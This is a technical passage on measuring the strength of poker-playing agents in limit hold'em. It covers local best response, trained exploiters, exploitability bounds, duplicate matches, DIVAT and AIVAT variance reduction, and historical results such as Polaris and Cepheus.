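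LBR keeps a list of the hands the agent might hold, with a probability for each. Poker players call this a *range*. Whenever the agent acts, LBR updates the range the same way the exact calculation updates its reach probabilities, then rescales it to sum to one. Like a best response, LBR has access to the agent's strategy but not to its cards.

When it is LBR's turn, it assumes that the agent will either fold at once or stay in, and that if the agent stays in, both players will check and call until the showdown. Folding counts as zero, and the chips already in the pot count as chips to be won. The values of the other actions are

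check or call: w × pot − (1 − w) × chips to call

bet or raise: f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + bet) − (1 − w′) × (chips to call + bet)]

where w is the chance of winning a showdown against the whole range, f is the chance that the agent folds, and w′ is the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold.

On the turn of Ann and Bob's hand, the board is again Q♥ 7♣ 2♠ 9♣ and the pot is 12 chips. Ann now plays the strategy under test, and LBR plays as Bob, who this time holds J♣ 10♣. Bob acts first, and a bet is four chips. Suppose Ann's range contains only three hands, with the invented probabilities below.

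| Ann's hand | Probability | How often she folds to a bet | River cards that win for Bob, out of 44 | Probability if she doesn't fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A♠ Q♠ | 0.40 | Never | 15 | 0.57 |
| A♥ K♥ | 0.40 | Half the time | 20 | 0.29 |
| 5♠ 5♥ | 0.20 | Half the time | 21 | 0.14 |

Any club gives Bob a flush, and any king or eight gives him a straight. A jack or a ten also beats the last two hands. Bob wins 41% of showdowns on average over the range, so checking is worth 0.414 × 12 = 4.96 chips.

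If Bob bets, Ann folds 30% of the time. The hands she keeps are stronger, and Bob beats them only 39.3% of the time. Betting is worth 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × (0.393 × 16 − 0.607 × 4) = 6.30 chips, so LBR bets. If Ann never folded, betting would be worth only 4.27 chips and LBR would check.

The figure of 6.30 is a rough estimate because it ignores the chance that Ann raises and the extra bet that Bob can win on the river when his flush comes in. LBR uses it only to choose an action. The hand then continues with Ann's real cards and responses, and the published result is the average number of chips LBR wins over many such hands. A bad estimate can make LBR play badly, but it can't inflate the result.

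LBR also takes little computation in limit hold'em. It needs the agent's strategy for every possible hand after each bet that LBR considers. According to Lisý and Bowling, this takes up to 1,326n + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary hand, where n is the number of bet sizes. They tried as many as 56 bets, and a batch of 1,000 hands could take eight hours. HULHE has one bet size at each decision, so the factor is at most 1,327, or about two for an agent that computes its strategy for all hands together.

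### Where local best response falls short

Lisý and Bowling tested LBR on an agent that always calls. With the competition's stacks of 200 big blinds, a best response wins about 50 big blinds per hand from it, by waiting for the last card and then betting everything on the better half of its hands. LBR won only 34, because it bet everything as soon as it was a slight favourite and sometimes fell behind later. When the researchers limited it to checking and calling in the first two rounds, it won 49.

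This problem should nearly disappear in HULHE, because a bet on the flop doesn't use up the chance to bet on the turn. Against an agent that always calls, betting whenever you are more likely than not to win is the right play.

Lisý and Bowling also evaluated a large no-limit bot that distinguished every hand but whose strategy covered only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything. Within those four actions, a full best response won 90 mbb/g from the bot, while LBR lost 536 mbb/g. LBR won 2,403 mbb/g when it could use bet sizes that the bot's strategy didn't cover, but bet sizes are fixed in limit hold'em. A good HULHE strategy resembles this bot without that weakness, so LBR will probably lose to it, and the result won't show whether the strategy's exploitability is 5 or 90 mbb/g.

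LBR may still detect errors caused by a coarse card abstraction. Using only folds and calls, which kept play within the bets covered by the bots' strategies, it won between 407 and 1,048 mbb/g from four competition bots.

LBR's results depend heavily on its settings. Against the University of Alberta's 2014 competition bot, LBR won 574 mbb/g with 56 bets available from the start, 721 with only folds and calls, and 4,675 when it used the 56 bets only from the turn onward. Each is a valid lower bound on exploitability, so the largest is the most informative. In HULHE the main setting is the round from which LBR may bet, so trying every option takes little effort.

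### Training an exploiter

Once the agent's strategy is fixed, its opponent faces a single-player problem with the agent as part of the environment, so any reinforcement learning method can search for a good response. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network together with a tree search that tries 800 continuations per decision. Before each continuation, the search draws a hand for the agent from its exact range, so the opponent knows how likely each hand is but not which one the agent holds.

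The first tests used games whose exact answers were known. In Leduc, the exploiter won 99.6% of the maximum possible amount from a random agent when it stored its values in a table, and 85.9% when it used a neural network. Against an agent trained with a standard learning method, the network version won 93.3%. In Liar's Dice, the corresponding figures were 97.4%, 94.2% and 96.8%. The exact calculation takes 30 microseconds in Leduc, while the learned version took 150 seconds, five million times as long.

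They then compared the exploiter with LBR on three simple hold'em agents. The figures are in big blinds per hand, summed over both seats.

| Agent | Exact value | Learned exploiter | LBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Picks actions at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

This may be a test on limit hold'em, but the paper is inconsistent: its text describes a no-limit game with four actions, while the caption to the results names limit hold'em. The exact value for the always-call agent suggests a limit game. Halved, it matches the 1,163 mbb/g that Johanson and colleagues calculated for HULHE, whereas in Lisý and Bowling's no-limit game the sum would be about 100 big blinds. LBR's near-perfect score against that agent would also be expected in a limit game. The random agent's value doesn't fit, because it would be 6.93 in HULHE rather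 than 8.80, though conventions for random play differ. The comparison should be rerun before anyone relies on it.

LBR failed against the random agent. It looks only one action ahead, and Timbers and colleagues think that beating this agent requires looking several ahead. The learned exploiter missed almost a third of the available winnings against an agent that never folds or raises, even though that agent is very easy to exploit. Since the two exploiters fail on different agents, it makes sense to run both and report the larger number.

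*OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for no-limit agents, includes local best response (LBR) and an exploiter that trains against the agent, then plays it in a separate match to measure how much the exploiter wins. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) proposed approximating a best response by combining a solver that looks a limited distance ahead with a model of the opponent.

The common approach now is to train a new policy with PPO to exploit the agent. Yu and colleagues did this for the three games that were too big for exact evaluation, including no-limit hold'em. Each exploiter had the same network design as the agents and trained for 10,000 updates, whichever algorithm had produced its opponent. Equal training is fair, but it doesn't make the bounds equally tight. They state that the results are lower bounds, and they also ran direct matches, which ranked the agents in broadly the same order.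 However, their solver and exploiter both relied on PPO, and an exploiter that learns the same way as the agent might overlook the same things.

### What a lower bound proves

Suppose an exploiter plays x₁ in seat 1 and x₂ in seat 2 against an agent with strategies σ₁ and σ₂. By definition neither x₁ nor x₂ can do better than the best response in that seat, so

[u₁(x₁, σ₂) + u₂(σ₁, x₂)] / 2 ≤ ε(σ).

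The inequality holds for any legal exploiter, however it was built. It fails if the exploiter can see the agent's cards, which is an easy bug to introduce when a search program has access to the full game state. Li and colleagues automatically check each candidate program's code for this bug before it plays.

The inequality applies to average winnings, which a match only estimates. Lisý and Bowling therefore used the bottom of the confidence interval. LBR won 3,302 ± 122 mbb/g from the least exploitable competition bot, so they concluded that every bot they tested could lose more than 3,180 mbb/g. Researchers who try many exploiters should also pick the winner on one set of hands and score it on another, because the winner on the first set will tend to have been lucky there.

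A small lower bound is hard to interpret. If an exploiter wins 300 mbb/g from agent A and 50 from agent B, then A is exploitable for at least 300, but B could be exploitable for 50 or 500. Showing that B is less exploitable would take an upper bound on B, and those are rare. Solvers that store regrets for the whole game can provide one, as the first section explained. Neural solvers generally can't, because nobody knows how large their networks' errors are across the game.

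Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter against several versions of a chess program as it improved. The exploiter learned to beat the version with 50,000 training steps but made no progress against any version with 100,000 or more. They doubt that the later versions' strength was the main reason. The exploiter started from random play and never won a game against those versions, so it had no wins to learn from. Even the finished program was far from perfect, and couldn't beat the standard engine Stockfish above its fifth difficulty level.

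True exploitability is never below zero, because an exploiter could copy the agent's own strategies and break even over the two seats. A negative result therefore adds no information, and the lower bound remains zero. *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) trained a no-limit agent that played about level with Slumbot, a strong competition bot, over 900,000 hands. LBR's result against this agent was −1,622.7 ± 158.9. This is no better evidence of safety than −400 would be, because the size of the loss shows how badly LBR plays against this agent and is little evidence of how well a good exploiter would do. Some of the paper's PPO exploiters also produced negative results in a simpler game, and the paper explains that those figures are only lower bounds.

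### Testing the exploiter first

Testing the exploiter on agents whose exploitability is known shows whether its low winnings are evidence of low exploitability. Naboulsi did this in versions of the auction small enough for exact calculation. He mixed random play into a near-equilibrium strategy to produce agents ranging from almost perfect to terrible, then compared the learned exploiter's winnings with the exact values. They agreed closely over the whole range.

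The test also gave Naboulsi a floor below which the exploiter couldn't distinguish agents. In a version of the auction with about 10⁷ positions, the exploiter won 1.77 from random play and 0.083 from a simple bidder that made one systematic mistake. It won 0.004 and 0.003 from two trained agents, with errors about as large as those winnings. He reports both agents as at the floor and doesn't rank them.

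*AlphaExploitem* (2026) studies agents that learn to exploit weak play and scores each by its winnings as a fraction of the best response's. It computes the best response's winnings exactly for a set of flawed opponents in Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. Fractions are easier to compare than raw winnings when one opponent is ten times as exploitable as another.

HULHE allows a better test than either of these, because the calibration can use the full game. A researcher with a slow agent can build several fast ones, such as a near-equilibrium strategy mixed with 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% random play, and calculate their exploitability exactly. Five such calculations would occupy a 128-core server for about three days. If the exploiter finds 90% of the available winnings against an agent exploitable for 1,000 mbb/g, half at 200 and none at 40, but wins nothing against the slow agent, this suggests that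 the slow agent's exploitability is probably below 200.

Always-call and always-raise are useful for debugging but too easy to be a good test of the exploiter, because they make huge mistakes in almost every hand. A strong agent's mistakes are small and spread over a vast number of situations, and the exploiter has to detect them even though luck can swing a single hand by thousands of mbb. Random errors may also be easier to find than a neural network's systematic errors, so the test set should include some abstraction-based strategies and some early checkpoints from a neural solver.

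### Agents that search during play

LBR can still work on agents that calculate each decision during play instead of storing a strategy. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a no-limit agent that solves a small part of the game each time it has to act. The same situation always leads to the same calculation and the same probabilities, so the agent has a fixed strategy even though it isn't stored. Each calculation also covers every hand the agent could hold, which is what LBR needs.

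LBR lost to DeepStack in all four settings that Moravčík and colleagues tried, by between 383 and 775 mbb/g. In one setting, LBR bet on the flop, where DeepStack depends most on its neural networks. They list the lower bound on DeepStack's exploitability as zero. They say the tests prove that DeepStack lacks the kind of weakness that let LBR win thousands of mbb/g from earlier bots, but not that it is flawless. They also prove an upper bound on exploitability, but it doesn't cover the version that played, which considered only a few bet sizes to save time.

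Many search programs use random sampling, so their answers vary slightly between runs. Their probabilities can be estimated with Lisý and Bowling's remedy for random strategies, which is to run the agent several times in the same position and average the results. The agent's real move should then come from a separate run, so that LBR has no extra information about that move. The bound remains valid even if the averages are rough.

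Computing time is a bigger obstacle for learned exploiters, which need far more hands than LBR. If an agent takes four seconds of thinking per hand, ten million training hands take more than a year on one machine. In chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues ran the exploiter's search against the agent's network alone, which responds much faster, and used the full agent only for the real games. In Go, the exploiter learned to beat every version of the agent by exploiting its misunderstanding of how the computer scored unfinished positions, although versions that searched longer took longer to beat.

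In small games, exact results can show which part of a search agent makes it more exploitable. Li and colleagues' programs guess the opponent's hidden cards before each simulated continuation. Replacing the default guessing method with one based on the opponent's earlier actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. An opponent who knows how the agent makes these guesses can choose actions that mislead it.

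## Playing matches and separating skill from luck

Any agent that can play a hand can play a head-to-head match, even if it is too slow for an exact exploitability calculation. But luck can hide the difference in skill, because the gap between two strong programs can be a hundredth of a big blind per hand, while Ann lost nine big blinds in a single hand.

### How long a match has to be

A match program deals hands from a random number generator with a recorded seed, logs all the cards and actions, and scores each agent by its mean winnings per hand. In HULHE the standard deviation of a single hand, which measures how widely results scatter around their mean, is about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 mbb. Johanson gives 5,103 for a million hands between two of the University of Alberta's programs. After N independent hands, the 95% confidence interval around the mean is

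± 1.96 × 5,000 / √N mbb/g.

A match of 100,000 hands therefore gives ±31 mbb/g, which is too wide to separate most good programs. Halving the interval requires four times as many hands, so an interval of ±2 mbb/g takes (9,800 / 2)² hands, or about 24 million. Johanson reports in a 2007 master's thesis that most of the Alberta programs could play thousands of hands a second. At 1,000 a second, 24 million hands take less than seven hours. A person playing about 40 hands an hour would need 25,000 hours to play one million.

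A match should be longer than the formula suggests. Suppose one agent is truly 10 mbb/g better and the match is just long enough for an interval of ±10, which is 960,000 hands. The measured difference will be below 10 half the time, and the interval will then include zero. For an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero, the match needs about twice as many hands. The formula also assumes that hands are independent, which is true for two fixed strategies but only roughly true if an agent adapts to its opponent.

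The public tree walk that computes a best response can also compute the exact result between two stored strategies without a match, if it averages over the second agent's actions instead of picking the best one. This should take about as much compute as an exploitability calculation, 76 CPU-days. At 1,000 hands a second, a match takes less compute unless the confidence interval has to be as narrow as about ±0.1 mbb/g.

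### A lifetime of hands

Bowling and colleagues used the same arithmetic to decide when they could call the game essentially solved. They imagined someone who plays the best response without error for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The standard error, meaning the standard deviation of the player's average result, would be 5,000 / √61,320,000, or 0.64 mbb/g. To show a win in a one-sided test at 95% confidence, the player would need to average at least 1.64 standard errors above zero, which is 1.05 mbb/g. They set the threshold for calling the game essentially solved at 1 mbb/g.

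Cepheus, with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, is just under the threshold. Even after a lifetime of perfect play, its opponent would have about a 6% chance of being behind. But the threshold depends on how many hands a human can play. A program that had stored the best response could play 61 million hands in 17 hours, and would soon have enough hands to show that Cepheus isn't perfect.

### Playing every deal twice

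In a *duplicate match*, the two agents play each deal twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. Suppose agent X sits in Bob's seat in the sample hand and wins 18 chips with three nines. In the replay, agent Y has the nines but calls on the turn instead of raising, and wins 14. X is 4 chips ahead over the two hands, or one big blind per hand, and most of the luck of getting three nines has cancelled out.

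The match software resets the programs' memory before the replay so that they can't use information from the first hand. People can't erase their memory, so in matches against humans, two people play as a team in separate rooms, each against a separate copy of the program. Each person gets the cards that the program gets in the other room.

In each of its matches against older programs, Cepheus played a million deals in each seat, or two million hands, and the published intervals ranged from ±2.4 to ±3.0 mbb/g. Two million independent hands would give ±6.9. The duplicate format therefore removed 81% to 88% of the variance, which is equivalent to playing five to eight times as many independent hands. Johanson's rule of thumb is more cautious. It puts the standard deviation of a duplicate pair's average result at about 1,800 mbb/g for two strong players, which makes duplicate play equivalent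 to about four times as many hands. The table uses Johanson's estimate.

| 95% interval (mbb/g) | Independent hands | Hands in a duplicate match |
|---|---|---|
| ±50 | 38,000 | 10,000 |
| ±10 | 960,000 | 250,000 |
| ±2 | 24 million | 6.2 million |
| ±1 | 96 million | 25 million |

To get this benefit, the confidence interval has to be calculated from the spread of the pair results, with each pair counted as one observation. Applying the formula for independent hands to two million duplicate hands gives an interval more than twice as wide as it should be. It also helps to check whether a paper's "million games" means a million deals or a million hands.

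Duplicate play cancels luck best when the two agents play alike. If one folds a weak hand before the flop and the other calls with it and hits a good flop, the luck doesn't cancel across the pair of hands. The same happens when the two humans on a team have very different styles.

### Correcting for the cards

Another approach is to estimate how lucky each card was and subtract that from the result. DIVAT, which Darse Billings and Morgan Kan of the Alberta group published in 2006, was the first such tool for poker. It works out how a simple baseline strategy, which bets according to the strength of its cards and never bluffs, would have done with both players' cards. This baseline gives every position a value V, and the corrected result is

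chips won − sum over cards dealt of [V after the card − average V over all the cards that could have come].

We can compute one of these terms, for the turn card in Ann and Bob's hand, using a simpler value function that Johanson calls bet-call. It assumes that one player bets and the other calls in every remaining round. Before the turn, each player has put in 6 chips, and the two remaining rounds would bring this to 14. Of the 990 possible pairs of turn and river cards, Ann's pair of queens wins with 911 and Bob's nines win with 79, so the position is worth 14 × (911 − 79) / 990 = 11.77 chips to Ann. After the nine of clubs comes on the turn, she loses with every river card, so the position is worth −14. Her bad luck on the turn was therefore 25.77 chips. She lost 18 chips in the hand, so this correction alone changes her result to +7.77. The river needs no correction because every card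 had the same value to her. The program also corrects for the private cards and the flop.

The correction favours neither player in the long run, because the dealer's probabilities are known and V's deviation from its own average is zero on average, whatever V is. A bad value function therefore removes less luck but leaves the estimate *unbiased*, meaning that its average is still the true win rate. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues proved this in 2006. In 2009 Martha White and Michael Bowling published MIVAT, which replaces the baseline strategy with a value function learned from past hands.

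All these methods need both players' cards, even when someone folded. A version of DIVAT that corrected only the hands that reached a showdown gave one program a win rate that was wrong by 81 ± 9 mbb/g. Matches between programs can easily avoid this problem because the dealer can log both players' cards in every hand.

### Averaging over hands the agent could have held

In 2008 Johanson, Bowling and two colleagues published a method that uses the agent's own strategy to get more information from each hand. Suppose Ann is the agent and Bob is her opponent. Bob can't see Ann's cards, so he would have acted the same way whatever she held, provided that she bet the same way. One real hand therefore also shows what would have happened with any other cards that Ann could have held. The researchers call these results *imaginary observations*. The program weights the result for each possible set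 of cards by the probability that Ann gets those cards and plays them this way, which is a form of importance sampling.

In the earlier showdown example, which uses invented probabilities, Ann reaches the end of the river with one of six hands. Bob holds the two nines, which rules out one of these hands and leaves five. Queens (probability 0.10) beat him and win 18 chips. The other four hands, with a total probability of 0.40, lose 18. The estimate is 18 × (0.10 − 0.40) / 0.50 = −10.8 chips, whereas Ann actually lost 18 with the king and queen of spades.

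This is unbiased because it replaces the actual result with its average, given Bob's cards, the public cards and the betting. Averaging never increases the variance. But the method requires the agent's exact probabilities and doesn't remove the luck in the public cards, so it helps most when combined with DIVAT. The table gives the standard deviations from a million HULHE hands between two Alberta programs.

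| Method | Standard deviation (mbb/g) | Hands needed, compared with counting chips |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 5,103 | 100% |
| Averaging over possible hands | 4,213 | 68% |
| Bet-call correction | 2,891 | 32% |
| Both of these | 2,146 | 18% |
| DIVAT | 1,935 | 14% |
| Averaging, bet-call and earlier folds | 1,778 | 12% |

The last row also includes the results the agent would have had by folding earlier in the hand. This doesn't help on its own, but it does when added to the other two.

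The same method can estimate how well a strategy would do without playing it. Johanson and colleagues used hands played by one program to evaluate another. Simple reweighting gave a standard deviation of 62,543 mbb/g, too high to be useful, but the combined method reduced it to 2,514. The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the strategy that played the hands has some chance of taking every action that the evaluated strategy might take.

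### Correcting for the agent's own choices

A good poker strategy often chooses actions at random, which also adds luck. AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) corrects for these choices. As Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) explain in *AIVAT*, an agent with a known strategy is like the dealer because it draws its actions from known probabilities. Each correction is the estimated value before the choice minus the estimated value after it, with both averaged over all the hands the agent could have had.

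Suppose Ann is equally likely to have a strong hand or a weak one. She always bets the strong hand and bets the weak one half the time. The value function assigns 12 chips to betting the strong hand, −4 to betting the weak one and −2 to checking the weak one. Before she acts, her position is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.25 × (−4) + 0.25 × (−2) = 4.5 chips. If she bets, the strong hand is twice as likely as the weak one and the position is worth (2 × 12 − 4) / 3 = 6.67, so AIVAT subtracts 2.17 from her score. If she checks, she must have the weak hand, worth −2, so AIVAT adds 6.5. She bets 75% of the time and checks 25%, so the average correction is −0.75 × 2.17 + 0.25 × 6.5 = 0. The average would be zero for any values, as it is with the cards.

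The full AIVAT estimate starts from the average over possible hands at the end and adds the corrections for the cards and for the agent's actions. It needs only one agent's strategy. In Leduc hold'em, with a near-perfect value function and two copies of an equilibrium strategy, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from 3.5 chips to 0.006 using one player's strategy. It works well with only one strategy because an equilibrium player mixes only between actions of equal value, so the opponent's random choices hardly change the expected result.

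AIVAT reduces the standard deviation less when its value function doesn't fit the players. Burch and colleagues tested the equilibrium strategy against an agent that calls or raises at random, using values from equilibrium play. The standard deviation fell from 5.8 chips to 1.4 when AIVAT used only the equilibrium player's strategy, but only to 1.8 when it used both players' strategies. In no-limit hold'em, with values from a very small abstraction, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 68%, so a match needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. For HULHE, the values could come from Cepheus, which should fit a match between two near-equilibrium programs very well.

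### Choosing the value function first

The guarantee holds only if researchers choose the value function before they see the hands. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, instead fitted the values to the hands they were evaluating, 10,000 published hands between Pluribus, a six-player no-limit program, and human professionals. When they minimised the variance, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/g, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. When they chose values to make each player look as good or as bad as possible, they got overwhelmingly significant results both that every player had won and that every player had lost.

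Learning values from one set of hands and applying them to another is safe. Kim and Sandholm did this in their second experiment, where they also gave less weight to hands whose values were uncertain. The weighting reduced the standard error from 99 mbb/g for their unweighted estimate to 75 mbb/g, equivalent to needing 43% fewer hands. Counting chips gave a standard error of 88 mbb/g, so the saving compared with that method is about 27%. The weighting can introduce bias if the weights are related to the results.

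### AIVAT in a current benchmark

AIVAT is now mainly used publicly in no-limit poker. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that lets anyone test an agent against GTO Wizard AI, a strong commercial program. The service has access to its own program's probabilities, so a visiting agent only has to send its moves. The same arrangement would work for HULHE with Cepheus as the opponent.

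In the first tests, language models played 5,000 hands each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 finished 291 mbb/g ahead in chips. Averaging over the hands that GTO Wizard AI could have held reduced this to 55. Luck with the cards had gained the model another 96, and luck in GTO Wizard AI's random choices another 138. Subtracting both leaves a corrected score of −178. The 5,000 hands took 636 hours and cost $1,915. Getting the same precision without AIVAT would have taken ten times as many hands and cost about $19,000.

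Even with AIVAT, 5,000 hands don't settle the order of the best models. The margins in the main results would also mislead most readers, because some are one standard error and others are 1.96 standard errors. With 95% margins for all of them, the top four scores are −160 ± 60, −178 ± 73, −182 ± 76 and −204 ± 86 mbb/g, and any of these models could be the best. Larger differences do show up. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used the benchmark to test a method that gives language models expert poker advice at each decision. GPT-5.5 scored −57 ± 21 with the advice and −132 ± 25 without it. If those margins are standard errors, the improvement is a little more than twice its standard error.

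### From matches to a ranking

The Annual Computer Poker Competition used two methods to rank agents from their match results. *Total bankroll* ranks agents by their average winnings across matches against every other agent. *Instant runoff* removes the agent with the lowest average, recalculates the others' averages without its matches, and repeats until one agent is left.

Suppose A beats B by 10 mbb/g and C by 50, while B beats C by 300. B's average is 145 and A's is 30, so B wins the total bankroll event. In an instant runoff, C is eliminated first with an average of −175, and A then wins because it beats B. Total bankroll rewards agents that win a lot from weak opponents, and the result can depend on who enters. Instant runoff rewards agents that don't lose to other strong agents, and adding a very weak entrant usually doesn't change the winner.

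The 2007 competition had two limit events, one for equilibrium play and one for agents that learn during a match. For the learning event, Johanson gives results both for the full field and without the bottom third, a compromise between the two approaches. Tiny margins separate strong programs in a runoff, so each elimination needs a match long enough to measure them. By 2014 the limit programs were so close that the organisers dropped the limit runoff. The competition ended in 2018, according to Provost and colleagues.

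### Polaris against professionals

The Alberta group's program Polaris played two series of duplicate HULHE matches against professionals. In July 2007 it faced Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in four matches of 500 deals, each played in two rooms. A match was a tie unless one side finished more than 25 big blinds ahead. Polaris won one, tied one and lost two. In 2008 it played six such matches against a team of limit specialists that included Matt Hawrilenko, whom many professionals considered the best in the world at this game. It won three, tied one and lost two. This was the first time a poker program had beaten human professionals in a meaningful competition.

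The matches were too short for those scores to mean much. A lead of 25 big blinds over 1,000 hands is 25 mbb/g, while the standard error of a 500-deal duplicate match is about 80 mbb/g. Two equal teams would therefore finish within 25 big blinds of each other, and so tie, only about a quarter of the time. In the second match of 2007, Polaris lost 319 mbb/g to Laak and won 503 from Eslami on the same deals. When DIVAT is combined with imaginary observations, Polaris's estimated lead is 66 mbb/g against Laak and 59 against Eslami.

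Johanson later applied this combination to both events and reported a mean and standard deviation for each match. The table pools these results by year, with 95% intervals.

| Event | Polaris's matches | Chips (mbb/g) | DIVAT (mbb/g) | DIVAT with imaginary observations (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1 win, 1 tie, 2 losses | −10 ± 78 | 23 ± 57 | 52 ± 27 |
| 2008 | 3 wins, 1 tie, 2 losses | 33 ± 67 | 40 ± 50 | 61 ± 27 |

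Polaris was probably the better player in both years, even though it lost the first event. The last figure for 2008 covers only five matches, because a technical error destroyed the record of which strategy Polaris had used in the sixth. Johanson counts one of the five as a loss for Polaris, but the estimate for that match is only −4 mbb/g, which would be a tie under the 25-big-blind rule. DIVAT's baseline predates both events, so nobody could have fitted it to the results.

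In 2007 the group changed Polaris's strategy between matches, and in 2008 the program used imaginary observations to choose among five strategies as it played, so each estimate is for a mixture of strategies. The program's only win in 2007 came from an unusually aggressive strategy, but the corrected scores are too noisy to show whether it was better than the equilibrium strategy. The aggressive strategy earned 62 mbb/g, and the equilibrium strategy earned 47 and 65 in its two matches, all with standard errors of about 27. Laak and Eslami nevertheless found the aggressive strategy much harder to play against.

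### Cepheus against the public

After Cepheus's release in January 2015, anyone could play it online in matches of 100 hands. Over about two years, 39,564 usernames played 3.56 million hands, and Cepheus won 169.9 ± 5.2 mbb/g. This is weak evidence of how well it plays against good players, since only 7,878 of the usernames finished a match. Players may also have kept playing when ahead and quit when losing.

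Bowling and colleagues wanted to measure how Cepheus did against the better players, but choosing the players with the best results would mostly select the lucky ones. They kept the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, about 2,150 hands each on average. Over that many hands, a player's average result has a standard error of about 108 mbb/g, so even if all 821 were equally good, the top fifth would appear to be about 150 mbb/g better than average.

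To avoid this, they split each player's hands into a ranking set and a test set. Each set got two of every four consecutive hands, one from each seat. They sorted the players into five equal groups by their results on the ranking hands and measured Cepheus's winnings only on the test hands. Lucky cards in the ranking hands could move a player up a group but didn't count toward that group's score.

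| Group, by results in the ranking hands | Cepheus's winnings in the test hands (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | 225 |
| Second | 195 |
| Middle | 119 |
| Fourth | 106 |
| Top fifth | 87 |

Even the top group lost more than the professionals' target of 50 mbb/g, and more than any of the Alberta group's older programs lost to Cepheus. The order of the top two groups is uncertain, because each figure would have an interval of about ±23 mbb/g if the hands were spread evenly. The ranking is also rough, because each player's result in the ranking half has a standard error of about 150 mbb/g, as large as the difference between the top and bottom groups. Some strong players will have ended up in lower groups and some weak ones in the top group, so the best human players on the site probably lost less than 87 mbb/g.

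## Why exploitability and match results rank agents differently

Johanson and colleagues calculated the exact exploitability of seven agents from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and Johanson later published their match results against three of the competition's agents. Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's agent, appears twice because the group entered different versions in the runoff and bankroll events. All figures are in mbb/g, and the match columns give the winnings of the agent on the left.

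| Agent | Exploitability | Against Rockhopper | Against Hyperborean (runoff) | Against PULPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (runoff) | 135 | −3 ± 2 | | 2 ± 4 |
| Hyperborean (bankroll) | 141 | −1 ± 4 | 3 ± 4 | 9 ± 4 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 | 3 ± 6 | 1 ± 5 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | | 3 ± 4 | 7 ± 5 |
| GS6 | 318 | −37 ± 6 | −31 ± 5 | −32 ± 6 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 | −2 ± 4 | |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 | −70 ± 5 | −125 ± 5 |

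Rockhopper ranked first in the competition and beat Hyperborean by about 3 mbb/g in their match, although a best response would win more than twice as much from Rockhopper as from Hyperborean. PULPO, the second most exploitable of the seven agents, won the total bankroll event.

The last column shows why PULPO won. PULPO lost slightly to four of its six rivals, but won 32 mbb/g from GS6 and 125 from Littlerock. Its average over the six is 23 mbb/g, and nine tenths of the total came from Littlerock. Rockhopper beat all six of its rivals but averaged 22. The real event had more entrants, but PULPO won it the same way, by taking more from weak opponents than the safer agents did.

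The two measures can also agree. Johanson repeated the comparison with four agents from the 2012 competition, and the least exploitable of them, Slumbot at 91 mbb/g, won both the runoff and the bankroll event.

### Eight Alberta agents against Cepheus

Results against a field of competitors are hard to interpret because each competitor has its own flaws. Bowling and colleagues instead used Cepheus as the common opponent for the Alberta group's older agents. The last column gives each agent's loss to Cepheus divided by its exploitability, which is the share of the possible winnings that Cepheus collected.

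| Agent | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 | 9% |
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26.2 ± 3.0 | 9% |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 | 8% |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 | 9% |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 | 4% |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 | 8% |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 | 8% |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 | 25% |

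Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents, the correlation equals 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n³ − n). The squared differences add up to 22 here, so the correlation is 1 − 132/504, or about 0.74.

The two rankings agree fairly well, mostly because both scores improved over time. All eight agents come from one laboratory, and each generation had better abstractions and more computing power. Hyperborean 2009 alone contributes 16 of the 22 in the sum of squared rank differences, and without it the correlation is 0.96. Ranks also ignore the size of the differences between agents. CFR-BR was almost two thirds less exploitable than Hyperborean 2011 but did no better against Cepheus.

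Against a near-perfect opponent, Hyperborean 2009 lost 3.6 mbb/g less than its 2008 predecessor. The 95% interval on that difference is about ±3.7, so the improvement is probable but not certain. Hyperborean 2009 clearly did better than the two 2007 agents, by 8.5 ± 3.9 and 7.3 ± 4.0 mbb/g, even though it is exploitable for 441 mbb/g and they are exploitable for 276 and 298.

The last column is more informative than the correlation. For six of the agents, Cepheus collected 8% or 9% of what a best response would have won. The two exceptions are the agents that the group built in a new way, Hyperborean 2009 with strategy grafting and CFR-BR with a new solving algorithm. The two measures give much the same ranking for agents built alike, but a new method can change one measure without changing the other.

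### What a match result can and cannot reveal

Exploitability limits match results from both sides. If A plays B with equal time in both seats, A's average winnings m satisfy

−ε(A) ≤ m ≤ ε(B),

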